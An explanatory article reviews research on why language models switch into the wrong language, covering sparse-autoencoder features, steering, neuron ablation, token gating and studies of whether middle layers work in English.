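The pattern of errors helps to distinguish a default language from a wrong guess about which language to use. Llama 3 mostly defaulted to English, whatever language the user wrote in. Opus 4.6 and the models in *OLA* followed cues in the prompt instead. Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in five different languages, and the *OLA* models moved toward Korean, Chinese or Indonesian depending on the nouns in an English question.

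Naming the language in the prompt is a good remedy for a wrong guess, but may not overcome a strong default. The models in *OLA* nearly always used the right language once the prompt named it, so they were able to use it and had only chosen wrongly. Llama 3 70B still failed on most English prompts that named another language. Anthropic does not report whether adding "Reply in English" would have helped with the early versions of Opus 4.6.

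Developers may have to balance the risk that a model falls back on English against the risk that it slips into another language. More multilingual examples reduce the pull toward English, but training that makes a model more likely to answer in Korean could also make it do so when an English speaker uses only a few Korean words. *OLA*'s comparison of base and finished models is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A training set that addresses both errors would need mixed-language prompts with English replies, as well as ordinary questions and answers in many languages.

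## What happens inside the network when it switches language, and can this be prevented?

When a model switches language by mistake, a good word in the right language is usually among its top candidates. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the points where Alibaba's Qwen3-8B switched to the wrong language while translating from English into languages such as Arabic and Korean. A token in the right language was among the top three candidates 99% of the time, but a token in the wrong language scored highest 57% of the time. Always taking the top token therefore helped little, reducing the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

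### Where the wrong word gets its score

When Llama 3 8B switches to the wrong language, the step that fails is the late change from English to the requested language, mentioned in the first section. Nie and colleagues found that this change took place in correct replies, while English remained dominant through the last layers in faulty ones.

They then looked for the neurons responsible. The feed-forward part of each Llama 3 8B layer has 14,336 neurons, each of which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, multiplied by an activation that depends on the text. A neuron's importance is the amount by which it raises the log probability of the wrong-language token:

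importance = log p(token, with the neuron) − log p(token, without it)

The 300 most important neurons for each error were mostly in the final layers. The measure may exaggerate this because it counts only a neuron's direct effect on the token, and neurons in early layers affect the token mainly through later layers.

Part of a token's score has nothing to do with the text. The model's final step stores a list of numbers for every vocabulary entry, and a token's score is the dot product of this list and the hidden state, which means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding up the results. The same score can be written as:

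score = length of the hidden state × length of the token's list × cosine of the angle between them

The cosine measures how well the token fits. Suppose a Thai token has a cosine of 0.50 and a Chinese one 0.45. If the Chinese token's list is 20% longer, it scores 0.54 against the Thai token's 0.50, although it fits less well. Zhang and colleagues found that 10.7% of Qwen3-8B's Chinese and Japanese tokens had lists among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens in scripts such as Arabic, Thai and Korean.

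Zhang and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because English and Chinese tokens both tend to have long lists and models still confuse the two. OpenAI's gpt-oss had no Chinese or Japanese tokens in the longest 5%, yet 0.38% of its replies to Arabic and Hebrew programming tasks contained Chinese or Japanese characters.

### How to find a language feature

To see whether a hidden state leans toward Chinese, researchers need to know which part of it stands for Chinese. The sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic also used on Claude Opus 4.6, describes each hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large stock:

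hidden state ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, a fixed direction in the space of hidden states. Each a is an activation, the strength of that feature in this hidden state, and b is a constant. Alibaba's Qwen team released a set of these autoencoders with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). A hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 numbers, and the autoencoder for it has about 32,000 features but uses only the 50 or 100 most active at a time. Training rewards accurate reconstruction under this limit, which encourages features that each stand for something specific, such as a topic or a language.

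The autoencoder computes a value for each feature from the hidden state and sets negative values to zero. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, use the value before this step, called the pre-activation, because a negative value still shows how far the hidden state points away from the feature.

To find the features for Chinese, they gave every feature a score:

score for Chinese = mean activation on Chinese text − mean activation on text in the other languages

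In an invented example, a feature that averages 6 on Chinese text and 0.2 on text in other languages scores 5.8, while a feature for food that averages 2 in every language scores zero. The highest-scoring features are the language features for Chinese. A high score shows that a feature is active on Chinese text, but not that it affects what the model writes.

### The Chinese feature before a switch

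Deng and colleagues collected replies in which five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families used Chinese although the prompt didn't call for it. They aligned the replies at the first Chinese token and averaged the Chinese feature's pre-activation at each earlier position. In all five models, this average rose gradually over the tokens before the switch. *Qwen-Scope* reports the same experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

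The rise might serve as an early warning, but these averages include only replies that did switch. The feature might rise just as much in many replies that stay in Arabic, in which case a monitor based on it would raise many false alarms.

To test whether the feature matters for the output, the researchers subtracted it from the final layer's hidden state, at the token just before the switch:

x′ = x − λd

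Here x is the hidden state, d is the direction of the feature, and λ is the amount to subtract. Switching to Chinese became less common as λ increased. Subtracting the English feature instead made hardly any difference. The Chinese feature therefore influences the choice of language, and the effect does not result from just any change to the hidden state.

Because the subtraction takes place at the last layer, its effect is easy to work out. If e is a token's list of numbers in the final step, then, leaving aside a rescaling, the token's score changes as follows:

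new score = old score − λ(d · e)

Tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the Chinese feature all lose score. The experiment explains how a high value of the Chinese feature leads to a Chinese word, but not why the value rose.

The autoencoder can also help find what went wrong in an individual reply. *Qwen-Scope* describes an English prompt that a Qwen3 model answered partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the autoencoder's features by activation and found a Chinese-language feature near the top. When they suppressed it, the reply was entirely in English.

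Cross-layer transcoders, a related tool, give similar results. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* compared three ways of choosing language features from these transcoders in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B: by how strongly the features activate, by how often they activate, and by descriptions of them written by a language model. Features chosen in any of these ways could change the output language, and choosing by frequency worked best overall.

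### Keeping the language and carrying the meaning

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offers an explanation for why control over the output language fails. It identifies small groups of neurons that track the target language and describes two interacting processes. One maintains the target language, and the other represents the reply's meaning in a form shared across languages. The model tends to switch languages when the meaning process becomes too influential and weakens the language process.

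If meaning and language are partly separate, damage to one should sometimes leave the other intact. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) switched off 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B that, under its hypothesis, move a finished meaning into the output language. Many replies turned into gibberish, but some were coherent, relevant answers in a different language, such as English. Switching off 1,000 neurons of another type produced only gibberish.

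The conference study describes a weakened hold on the right language, while Deng and colleagues found an unusually strong signal for the wrong one. Deng and colleagues also tried training models to strengthen the right language's feature, but this reduced switching less than weakening the wrong one. Both explanations could still be true, since a weaker hold on Arabic may let the Chinese feature rise. The errors may also have different causes, since Nie and colleagues studied a model that wrote whole lines in English, while Deng and colleagues counted rare stray characters.

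Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, looked for language directions using principal component analysis instead of an autoencoder. This method finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. Because their texts were translations of each other, the largest difference was usually the language. In the final layer of two small models, the position along one such direction alone distinguished two languages 96–100% of the time.

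*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested whether directions of this kind control the output language in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. When Qwen3.5-2B was writing English, adding the direction for Chinese to its hidden states at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. When the model was steered from Chinese to English, the language direction reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, while a random direction left it at 86.6%.

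### Five ways to intervene

The table shows error rates for methods that intervene at different points. For steering, the study instead reports an index of how much a text mixes languages.

| Remedy and model | What it changes | What the test counted | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on language features, Qwen3-1.7B (Deng and colleagues) | weights | replies with stray Chinese | 0.81% | 0.22% |
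| The same, Qwen3-8B | weights | replies with stray Chinese | 0.96% | 0.66% |
| Training at the switching token, four models (*TLPO*) | weights | replies with a stray word, ignoring English | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Switching off 100 neurons, Llama 3 8B (Nie and colleagues) | neuron activations | lines in the wrong language | 64% | 22% |
| Steering toward English, Llama 3.2 1B (Goncharov and colleagues) | hidden states | mixing index after English–Chinese text | 0.64 | 0.03 |
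| Language Confusion Gate, Qwen3-8B (Zhang and colleagues) | tokens the software can draw | translations with stray Latin letters | 12.1% | 2.0% |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods by these figures. For example, Llama 3 8B had far more room for improvement than Qwen3-1.7B.

### Remedies that retrain the model

Subtracting a feature while the model runs has a practical drawback. The language signal is also present in earlier layers, so a change at the last layer has to be large to work, and large changes can damage other abilities. Deng and colleagues therefore moved the correction into training. They fine-tuned each model on example answers as usual, but added a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

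loss = usual loss + weight × sum of max(0, f − α)

For Korean text, for example, f is the pre-activation of a Chinese feature on a token, and α is that feature's average pre-activation on Korean text. If α is −2, the penalty is 3 when f is 1 and zero when f is −3. Over many examples, the model learns to keep the Chinese feature low when it writes Korean. Applying the penalty in several layers worked better and more reliably than applying it in one.

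The penalty prevented about six switches to Chinese per thousand replies in Qwen3-1.7B and three in Qwen3-8B. The baseline was the same models after the researchers gave them ordinary fine-tuning on data that was almost half Chinese, so these figures don't apply to Alibaba's finished assistants.

The researchers also tried two simpler methods. One lowered the probability of Chinese tokens directly during training, and the other rewarded the model for words in the right language. With Qwen3-1.7B, the first method left stray Chinese in 0.53% of replies and the second in 0.66%, compared with 0.22% for the feature penalty. With Qwen3-8B, the rate was 0.70% for both simpler methods and 0.66% for the feature penalty, so targeting the internal feature had almost no added benefit. The feature penalty had a larger advantage for switches to Korean in Qwen3-8B, reducing them from 0.43% to 0.07%, while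 the other two methods reduced them to 0.22–0.23%.

Some of the percentage changes printed beside these rates must be wrong, because the same fall from 0.96% to 0.70% is listed as 14% for the reward method and 27% for the token penalty.

The feature penalty had mixed effects on Qwen3-8B's other abilities, changing its results on seven benchmarks by between −2.9 and +2.4 points. A developer also needs a sparse autoencoder for every layer involved. Public collections such as *Qwen-Scope* make this easier, but the requirement still limits the method to particular models.

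*TLPO* needs no autoencoder. It lets the model write a reply, finds the first token in a wrong language and takes the 16 most likely candidates at that position. The model continues briefly from each one, because a single character can take several tokens, and a program checks whether the result is in the right language. Training then raises or lowers each candidate's probability:

push = probability × (reward − average reward) / Z

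The average is weighted by probability, and Z scales the pushes so that their sizes add up to 1. Suppose the only candidates are two Korean tokens, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a Ukrainian token with a probability of 0.4, and the reward is 1 for Korean and 0 for Ukrainian. The average reward is 0.5, and the pushes are +0.375, +0.125 and −0.5. The first Korean token gets three times the push of the second because it is three times as probable, so the relative probabilities of Korean words change as little as possible.

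This precision seems to preserve the model's other abilities. Across four models and four languages, mean accuracy on general tasks was 58.4% before training and 58.1% after. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced stray words about as well but lowered accuracy to 50.7%.

The training also lowered the probability of wrong-language tokens that were not among the candidates. *TLPO* conjectures that components shared by all words of a language cause this, an explanation that would fit the experiments with language features.

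The conference study reports less language switching after fine-tuning only a very small set of language-related neurons, which leaves most of the model unchanged.

### Remedies that act while the model runs

Switching off neurons requires no training, but the result depends on which neurons are chosen. Nie and colleagues first set to zero the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important at the switching points, which had no effect. The result in the table came from switching off the 100 neurons whose importance had dropped most in a version of Llama 3 8B with extra multilingual training. The side effects were small. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on a multilingual test of logical inference, and from 98.4% to 98.2% on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

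On average, 78% of lines were in the right language after the edit, compared with about 98% for the multilingual version. In Korean, the edited model reached only 40%. The averages don't support Nie and colleagues' view that the edit is on a par with multilingual training for most languages. A developer also needs the multilingual version to find the neurons, and could use it instead of the edited model. Nie and colleagues see one advantage in the edit, since the multilingual version sometimes added HTML tags to its answers.

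Steering adds a language direction to the hidden states as the model writes. Apart from principal component analysis, there is a simple way to get such a direction, which *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) applies to texts translated into many languages:

direction for Korean = mean hidden state on the Korean texts − mean over all languages

Since the texts have the same content in every language, subtracting the overall mean removes the content and leaves what is particular to Korean.

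It is hard to choose which layer to steer and how strongly. Srivastav found no layer that worked for every model, and strong steering in late layers often made the text repetitive. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes choosing the layer in advance, at a depth where hidden states contain both the structure that languages share and enough information to tell the languages apart. Goncharov and colleagues had to search for the right strength separately for each language pair, and small changes in strength could make the model repeat itself.

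Steering may also work less well where people need it most. A Japanese user who gets an English essay needs the model steered away from English, but in Srivastav's tests with English and one other language, this was less stable than steering toward English. Goncharov and colleagues steered only toward English. They gave the model talks that began in English and switched to another language halfway, and counted an English continuation as a success. Continuing in Chinese after a Chinese passage is not obviously wrong, so this test shows that steering can force English, not that it corrects mistakes.

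The Language Confusion Gate is a small network that filters tokens just before the model samples one, without changing the hidden states. It uses the last hidden state to predict which of four groups the next token may come from: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or all other scripts. The software then blocks any token from the other groups that could otherwise be sampled.

Zhang and colleagues trained the gate to predict which groups have tokens among the model's top candidates at each position in the training text. To pick the top candidates, they divided each token's score by the length of its list, which removes the advantage of long lists. Stray Latin letters appeared in 2.0% of Qwen3-8B's translations with this correction, and in 6.2% when the gate was trained without it.

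The gate had little effect on quality. Qwen3-8B's translation score stayed the same, and the share of programming tasks it solved on the first try fell from 67.9% to 67.2%. Training the gate for the largest model took about 12 hours on two graphics processors. The gate would help the best commercial models of 2025 less, since stray Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of translations by Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.67% by GPT-5 Chat.

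The four groups are too coarse to prevent many errors, though. Spanish and English are in the same group, so the gate cannot stop a Spanish reply from turning into English. Korean and Russian also share a group, which the gate never blocks, so it would not have blocked the Russian letters in OLMo's Korean replies. The gate also always allows the script of the previous word, so it can block the first English word in a Japanese reply but not the rest of a reply that is already in English.

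The token boost that Ukarapol and colleagues tested, described in the first section, also changes the tokens' scores just before the model samples one. An adaptive version varies the boost according to the model's confidence in the intended language. But someone has to specify that language, whereas the gate infers which scripts are permitted.

### When people want a mixture

Any method that suppresses a language can also remove words the user wants in that language. For example, a Korean programmer may want English function names in a Korean explanation, and a student of Chinese may want Chinese examples explained in English.

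Zhang and colleagues took Qwen3-8B translations in which human annotators considered the English words natural, and checked whether the gate would have allowed them. It would have allowed 86.7% and blocked the rest. They also tested sentences whose reference translation contains Latin letters. Qwen3-8B's translations of these sentences contained Latin letters 46% of the time without the gate and 26% with it. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 23%, so a rate this low is not necessarily a defect, but the gate removed some words that people would have wanted.

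Stricter rules against switching language reduce accuracy more. When *TLPO* treated every English word as an error, the share of clean replies rose from 63% to 78%, but accuracy on general tasks fell from 58.2% to 56.2%. Accuracy fell further with the other training methods. *TLPO* attributes these losses to the role of English in the models' knowledge, since many technical terms and abbreviations are English.

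We don't know how the feature penalty affects answers that should mix languages, because Deng and colleagues counted switches only on prompts whose answers should contain no Chinese. Translation quality hardly changed in Qwen3-8B, so the model could still write Chinese when a task clearly called for it, but this doesn't show whether it would still quote Chinese when explaining a Chinese proverb in English. During training, the penalty applies to every token of English text, including any that lead up to a Chinese quotation.

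None of these methods determines which language the person wants. Steering and token boosting must be given the target language. The gate relies on the model's predictions, so if the model treats an English question containing Korean nouns as a request for Korean, the gate will probably allow the Korean reply.

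## Do models process other languages by way of English?

The late change from English to the requested language in Llama 3 8B seems to support the popular idea that language models think in English and translate at the last moment. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 news report that describes conversations in Estonian this way.

The idea combines three claims that need separate evidence:

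- **Readable English.** Researchers can read English words out of the middle layers while the model works on text in other languages.
- **Closeness to English.** The hidden states in the middle layers are more similar to English than to any other language.
- **Dependence on English.** The model needs an English-like step to get to its answer.

A researcher may be able to read an English word from a hidden state that mostly contains other information, and a hidden state can resemble English without the model using the resemblance. A model's latent language is the language its middle layers appear to use, if there is one. The term does not refer to the language of a reasoning trace.

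### How to read a middle layer

The logit lens treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it came from the last one:

p = softmax(W_U h)

Here h is the hidden state after the usual rescaling, and each row of W_U is one token's list of numbers, so W_U h contains a score for each token. The model does the same calculation after its last layer, so the lens needs no extra training.

Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 2 with prompts that contain no English. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" and 雪 (snow), followed by "fleur" without a translation. The correct next token is 花, meaning "flower". In the 7-billion-parameter model, the lens showed the English word "flower" in the middle layers, and 花 ranked first only at the end.

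The researchers used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English equivalent, so they could compare the two probabilities directly. On average, the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, went through three phases when translating into Chinese:

| Layers | What the lens showed |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | probability spread almost evenly over all 32,000 tokens |
| 41–70 | the English word on top |
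| 71–80 | the Chinese word on top |

The pattern was similar when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect this is because each of these Chinese words has its own token. In German, French and Russian, where many of the words take several tokens, the probability of the English word rose first even in the repetition task.

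### English words or English-leaning concepts?

Wendler and colleagues do not conclude that Llama 2 translates into English first. They also found that until layer 70, only a small part of each hidden state affects the token scores. The rest points in directions that the lens cannot detect. The model can use these directions to store other information, such as the context and the target language.

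"Do Llamas Work in English?" suggests that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, and that English words are closest to those concepts because the model was trained mostly on English. Its training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

An invented example shows how this could make the lens produce English words. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for the meaning "flower" and one for the language, which is positive for Chinese and negative for English. The row for the token "flower" is (1, −0.5), and the row for 花 is (0.5, 1). In a middle layer the hidden state is (4, 0), which encodes the meaning but neither language. "Flower" then scores 4 and 花 scores 2, so the lens gives "flower" a probability of 88%. If later layers change the hidden state to (4, 3), the scores become 2.5 and 5, and 花 gets 92%.

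The hidden state in the middle layer is neutral between the languages, but the English word scores highest because its row in the unembedding matrix matches the meaning more strongly.

Word order is further evidence against a hidden English draft. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) had models translate phrases such as "the red apple" from German into French, where the noun comes before the adjective. Where the French noun was due, the lens showed "apple" in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and ranked it above "red". In the other direction, from French into German, it showed the English adjective first. A model translating an English draft word by word would have "red" next in both cases. The middle layers therefore contained English words in the order of the target language.

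### Longer texts and other training languages

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* makes the stronger claim that models choose the important words of a text in a representation close to English. Its researchers had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the lens showed the English equivalent of each word. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words from Gemma 2 27B, 69% from Mixtral 8x22B, 55% from Llama 3.1 70B and 41% from Aya-23 35B, a Cohere model trained on 23 languages.

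The words that appeared in English first were mostly nouns and verbs. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the French words, but the articles did not. In a Dutch sentence about growing vegetables, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken".

The same study also tested whether English affects the output. The researchers computed steering vectors for topics, for example by subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love", and added them to the model's hidden states as it wrote. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and stayed coherent. Vectors computed from English generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were both in another language. The researchers argue that in a language-neutral space, vectors from every language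 should work about equally well.

This is the best evidence that English has a special causal role, but the result has another possible explanation. These models have seen far more English than Dutch or Mandarin, so their hidden states for English text may be less noisy. An English vector would then be the best estimate of a direction that all languages share. The experiment shows that English-derived vectors influence replies in other languages, but it doesn't show that a model needs English to write them.

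If English words appear because English dominates the training text, a model trained on a different mixture should have a different latent language. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three models of the same size: Llama 2; Swallow, which is Llama 2 after further training on text that was 90% Japanese; and LLM-jp, which was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Since many Japanese words take several tokens, the researchers calculated each word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

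When the task was in Japanese, Llama 2 went through English, and Swallow showed both English and Japanese. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. LLM-jp's latent language also changed with the target language. In its middle layers, Japanese was more probable than English when the output was Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, and English was more probable when the output was French. When Swallow translated between French and Chinese, however, Japanese was more probable for French output than for Chinese output.

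In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues report a similar result for the smaller Aya-23. During translation, it activated representations of languages related to the ones in the task, whereas models trained mostly on one language relied on a single language. A latent language therefore doesn't have to be English, and a model can have more than one.

### Moving a meaning from one prompt to another

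With the logit lens, researchers can only observe hidden states. Activation patching tests what a hidden state does by copying it from one prompt into another while the model runs. If the output changes, the copied state contained information that the model uses.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B two prompts. The source prompt asked for the word "book" to go from German into Italian, and the target prompt for "lemon" to go from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state of the last token from the source prompt into the target prompt, at one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

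| Layer of the copied hidden state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) |

In layers 12 to 16, the copied hidden state changed the output language without changing the meaning. It already contained the language of the answer, but not yet the word to translate. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order for recalling facts.

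The model could still be using either one representation of "book" for all languages, or a separate one for each language, with a different conversion for each pair of languages. To find out which, the researchers averaged the hidden states for "book" from prompts with several different input and output languages, and put the average in place of the French word for "lemon". Llama 2 gave the Chinese word for "book", and with a higher probability than when the hidden state came from a single prompt. The same happened in five other models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya-23 8B. This suggests that the languages share one representation, because averaging separate ones should have produced a useless mixture.

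Llama 2 could also define the averaged concept. When the researchers inserted the average into a prompt asking for a definition, the model's definitions were at least about as good as those it gave when prompted with the word itself.

This is good evidence for a shared concept space, in which the same meaning has the same or a similar representation across languages. But it doesn't show that the space is neutral between languages. Although none of the prompts in the averaging test were in English, the average would work just as well if the model turned every word into something English-like.

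### Do English concepts work better than others?

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating a neutral space from an English one. It studies EuroLLM, a model for European languages, and compares hidden states averaged over many pairs of non-English languages with hidden states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. English made up half of the training text for the first 90% of training, so the English hidden states should be high-quality. If the model had to go through English, the English hidden states should also work best.

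The non-English averages worked less well only when the output was English, and then mainly early in training. When the output was Chinese or Russian, they worked as well or better. The researchers repeated the test on 26 versions of the model saved during training and found that the shared space emerged early. They saw no sign that the model first learned separate concepts for each language and merged them later.

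Their manual checks also make the benefit of averaging look smaller. The French word "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado". EuroLLM sometimes translated it as "avocado", and inserting an averaged concept changed this to "attorney", the answer scored as correct. The average had lost an ambiguity that exists in French but not in most of the other languages. So some of the higher scores come from choosing a different meaning rather than from translating better.

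EuroLLM has only 1.7 billion parameters, and the words tested were all nouns. Results for two larger models, which were tested only with English output, suggest that the findings may hold more widely. Dumas and colleagues also used simple concepts, and they note that words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

### Opposites in three languages

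In a 2025 article in its online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic studied how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used circuit tracing, which breaks the model's computation into features and follows how these features raise or lower one another's activation until the model picks a token.

The three languages used very similar circuits. Of the 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. The researchers then replaced parts of the circuit:

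- When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- When they replaced the language features in the early layers with those of another language, it gave the same answer in that language.

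The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese too. The synonym features began to change the answer at about the same strength in all three languages, as expected if the languages share this step. That strength was about four times the normal level, so these features may be only part of the mechanism.

English still had an advantage near the output. The shared features for "large" often raised the scores of English words more strongly and directly, while words in other languages depended more on separate features for producing words in those languages. The researchers describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

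Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. It also cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

### Translation without language pairs

In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) study how models translate whole sentences. An interlingua is an intermediate form that belongs to no particular language. If models translate through one, they need to read the source language and write the target language, but they don't need a special mechanism for each pair of languages. The researchers tested three predictions.

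First, it should be possible to predict translation quality from how good the model is at each language separately. They fitted this formula to the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23 8B:

translation score = a × skill in source language + b × skill in target language + c

The translation score measures overlap with a human translation, and a model's skill in a language is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in that language. For Llama, the formula explained 73.9% of the variation between language pairs. Adding a term for the product of the two skills raised this only to 74.1%. For Aya, the formula explained 51.0% with or without the extra term.

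Second, the same parts of the model should matter for every language pair and for other tasks. The researchers measured how much each attention head, a subunit of a layer's attention mechanism, contributed to correct translations in 56 translation directions. A few heads were among the 20 most important in all 56. Disabling the top ten heads for a target language reduced translation quality about twice as much as disabling ten random heads from the same layers, and also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The effect on judging grammar was smaller, so these heads do not matter equally for all language tasks.

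Third, training a model on ordinary text in a language should make it better at translating that language. Llama 3.1 8B is weak in Xhosa, a language of southern Africa. Its score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8 after training on text that was mostly Xhosa and contained no translations. Training on Xhosa sentences paired with their English translations gave a score of 24.9. A smaller Aya model improved 73% as much from text without translations as it did from sentence pairs.

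All of this fits an interlingua, but most of it would also fit translation through English. If a model translated French into Turkish by way of English, the quality would depend on how well it handles each language, and the formula would not need a term for the pair. The Xhosa test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because it translated into English. Brinton and colleagues show that translation relies heavily on shared machinery, but not how much that machinery is based on English. They also expect models to use other mechanisms.

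### Three probes of the same hidden states

Much of the disagreement about latent languages may come from differences between probes, which here means any methods that estimate a language from a hidden state. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three probes to the same hidden states and got different answers about the latent language.

The raw logit lens is the formula above. In the tests with open-ended text, the researchers had the model write a few tokens from a middle layer and identified their language with software.

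The tuned lens adds a correction before the formula. Hidden states in the middle layers may be arranged differently from those in the last layer, for which W_U is meant. The tuned lens therefore learns, for each layer, a table A and a list b that turn the hidden state into a prediction of the final one:

p = softmax(W_U (A h + b))

The third probe does not use the vocabulary. For each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from texts in each language and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each language's hidden states as a cloud with a center and a spread. The probability of a language at a given hidden state is the density of its cloud there divided by the total density of all the clouds. If the densities were 6 for Turkish, 3 for French and 1 for English, the probabilities would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

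The researchers used exam questions in ten languages, none of them English, and compared the methods' results in the second half of the layers. The raw logit lens gave English the most probability, while the tuned lens and the clouds favored the language of the question. The gap was especially clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where the raw lens still strongly favored English when the clouds already favored the language of the question.

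The tendency toward English also depended on the model. When translating between two languages other than English, Llama 2 gave the English word a fairly high probability through many layers. That probability was lower in Aya-23 8B and lowest in Apertus 8B, a Swiss model that did best of the three on exam questions in 44 languages. The probability of the correct word in the target language also rose in earlier layers in Apertus.

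The results for the clouds varied more between models. When the most probable language was not the language of the question, it was sometimes English and sometimes another language in Llama 2, often English for a stretch of layers in Aya-23, and almost never English in Apertus. In OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English, the clouds stayed apart in nearly all layers, which doesn't look like a single shared space.

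The raw lens and the clouds also gave conflicting results throughout the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus, the two models with public versions from different stages. The topic of the exam questions made little difference.

Each probe has a built-in bias. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may hide any English that appears in earlier layers, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clouds are fitted to hidden states grouped by input language, so a hidden state from the middle of a Turkish question will tend to look Turkish. The raw lens shows only what W_U makes visible, and it favors tokens with long rows. As described in the last section, English tokens tend to have long rows in some models, which could add to the lean toward English.

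Nobody knows the true latent language of a hidden state, so Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which probe is right. Their main models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they made no interventions. But their results mean the claim "the middle layers are in English" is incomplete without the name of the probe.

### Which claims hold for which models

It is well established that English words are readable in the middle layers of models trained mostly on English. In other models, the words at the raw logit lens largely depend on the training text:

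| Model | Training text | Words in the middle layers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% English | English | Wendler and colleagues |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then mostly Japanese | English and Japanese | Zhong and colleagues |
| LLM-jp | half English, half Japanese | Japanese or English, depending on the target language | Zhong and colleagues |
| Aya-23 8B | 23 languages | less English than in Llama 2 | Bayazit and colleagues |
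| Apertus 8B | many languages | little English | Bayazit and colleagues |
| mGPT | balanced, no dominant language | no English | *Separating Syntax from Language* |

These models differ in much more than their training languages, and mGPT has only 1.3 billion parameters. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) provides a more controlled test by comparing models trained on different proportions of English. It found that models use the same internal circuits for equivalent questions in different languages. According to *Separating Syntax from Language*, these shared representations were largely independent of the proportion of English in training. If so, a model can develop a shared concept space without a dominant language, and the English words that appear at the lens are a separate effect of having a dominant language.

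Whether the hidden states are closest to English depends on what they are compared with. In Llama 2, they are closer to the rows for English words than to those for Chinese words. When Bayazit and colleagues instead compared hidden states with those from English texts, English was only one of several languages that were closest. For Apertus, neither comparison points to English. The claim is therefore reasonable for Llama 2 if "English" means English words, doubtful for Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, and probably false for Apertus.

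Interventions in models from Llama 2 to Claude 3.5 Haiku support the idea that the answer depends on a step that languages share. In models trained mostly on English, that step probably has an English bias, but no experiment here shows that a model needs an English-like step. The steering results come closest, but they could arise because English vectors are less noisy than those from other languages. The EuroLLM results suggest that the step isn't needed, although only for single nouns in a small model.

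### Why the reply need not be in the latent language

The hidden states contain the output language separately from the meaning. In Llama 2 7B, Dumas and colleagues could change the output language from layer 12 onward, while the logit lens shows English words only from about the middle of the 32 layers. So by the time the lens shows "flower", the hidden state already contains the information that the answer should be in Chinese. This counts against the simple explanation that unwanted English replies occur because models work in English and sometimes fail to translate.

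English can appear often in a model's internal representations even when the model answers in the right language. The English equivalent appeared there for more than half of the Mandarin words that Llama 3.1 70B wrote, yet the assistant version of this model nearly always replied in the language of the prompt.

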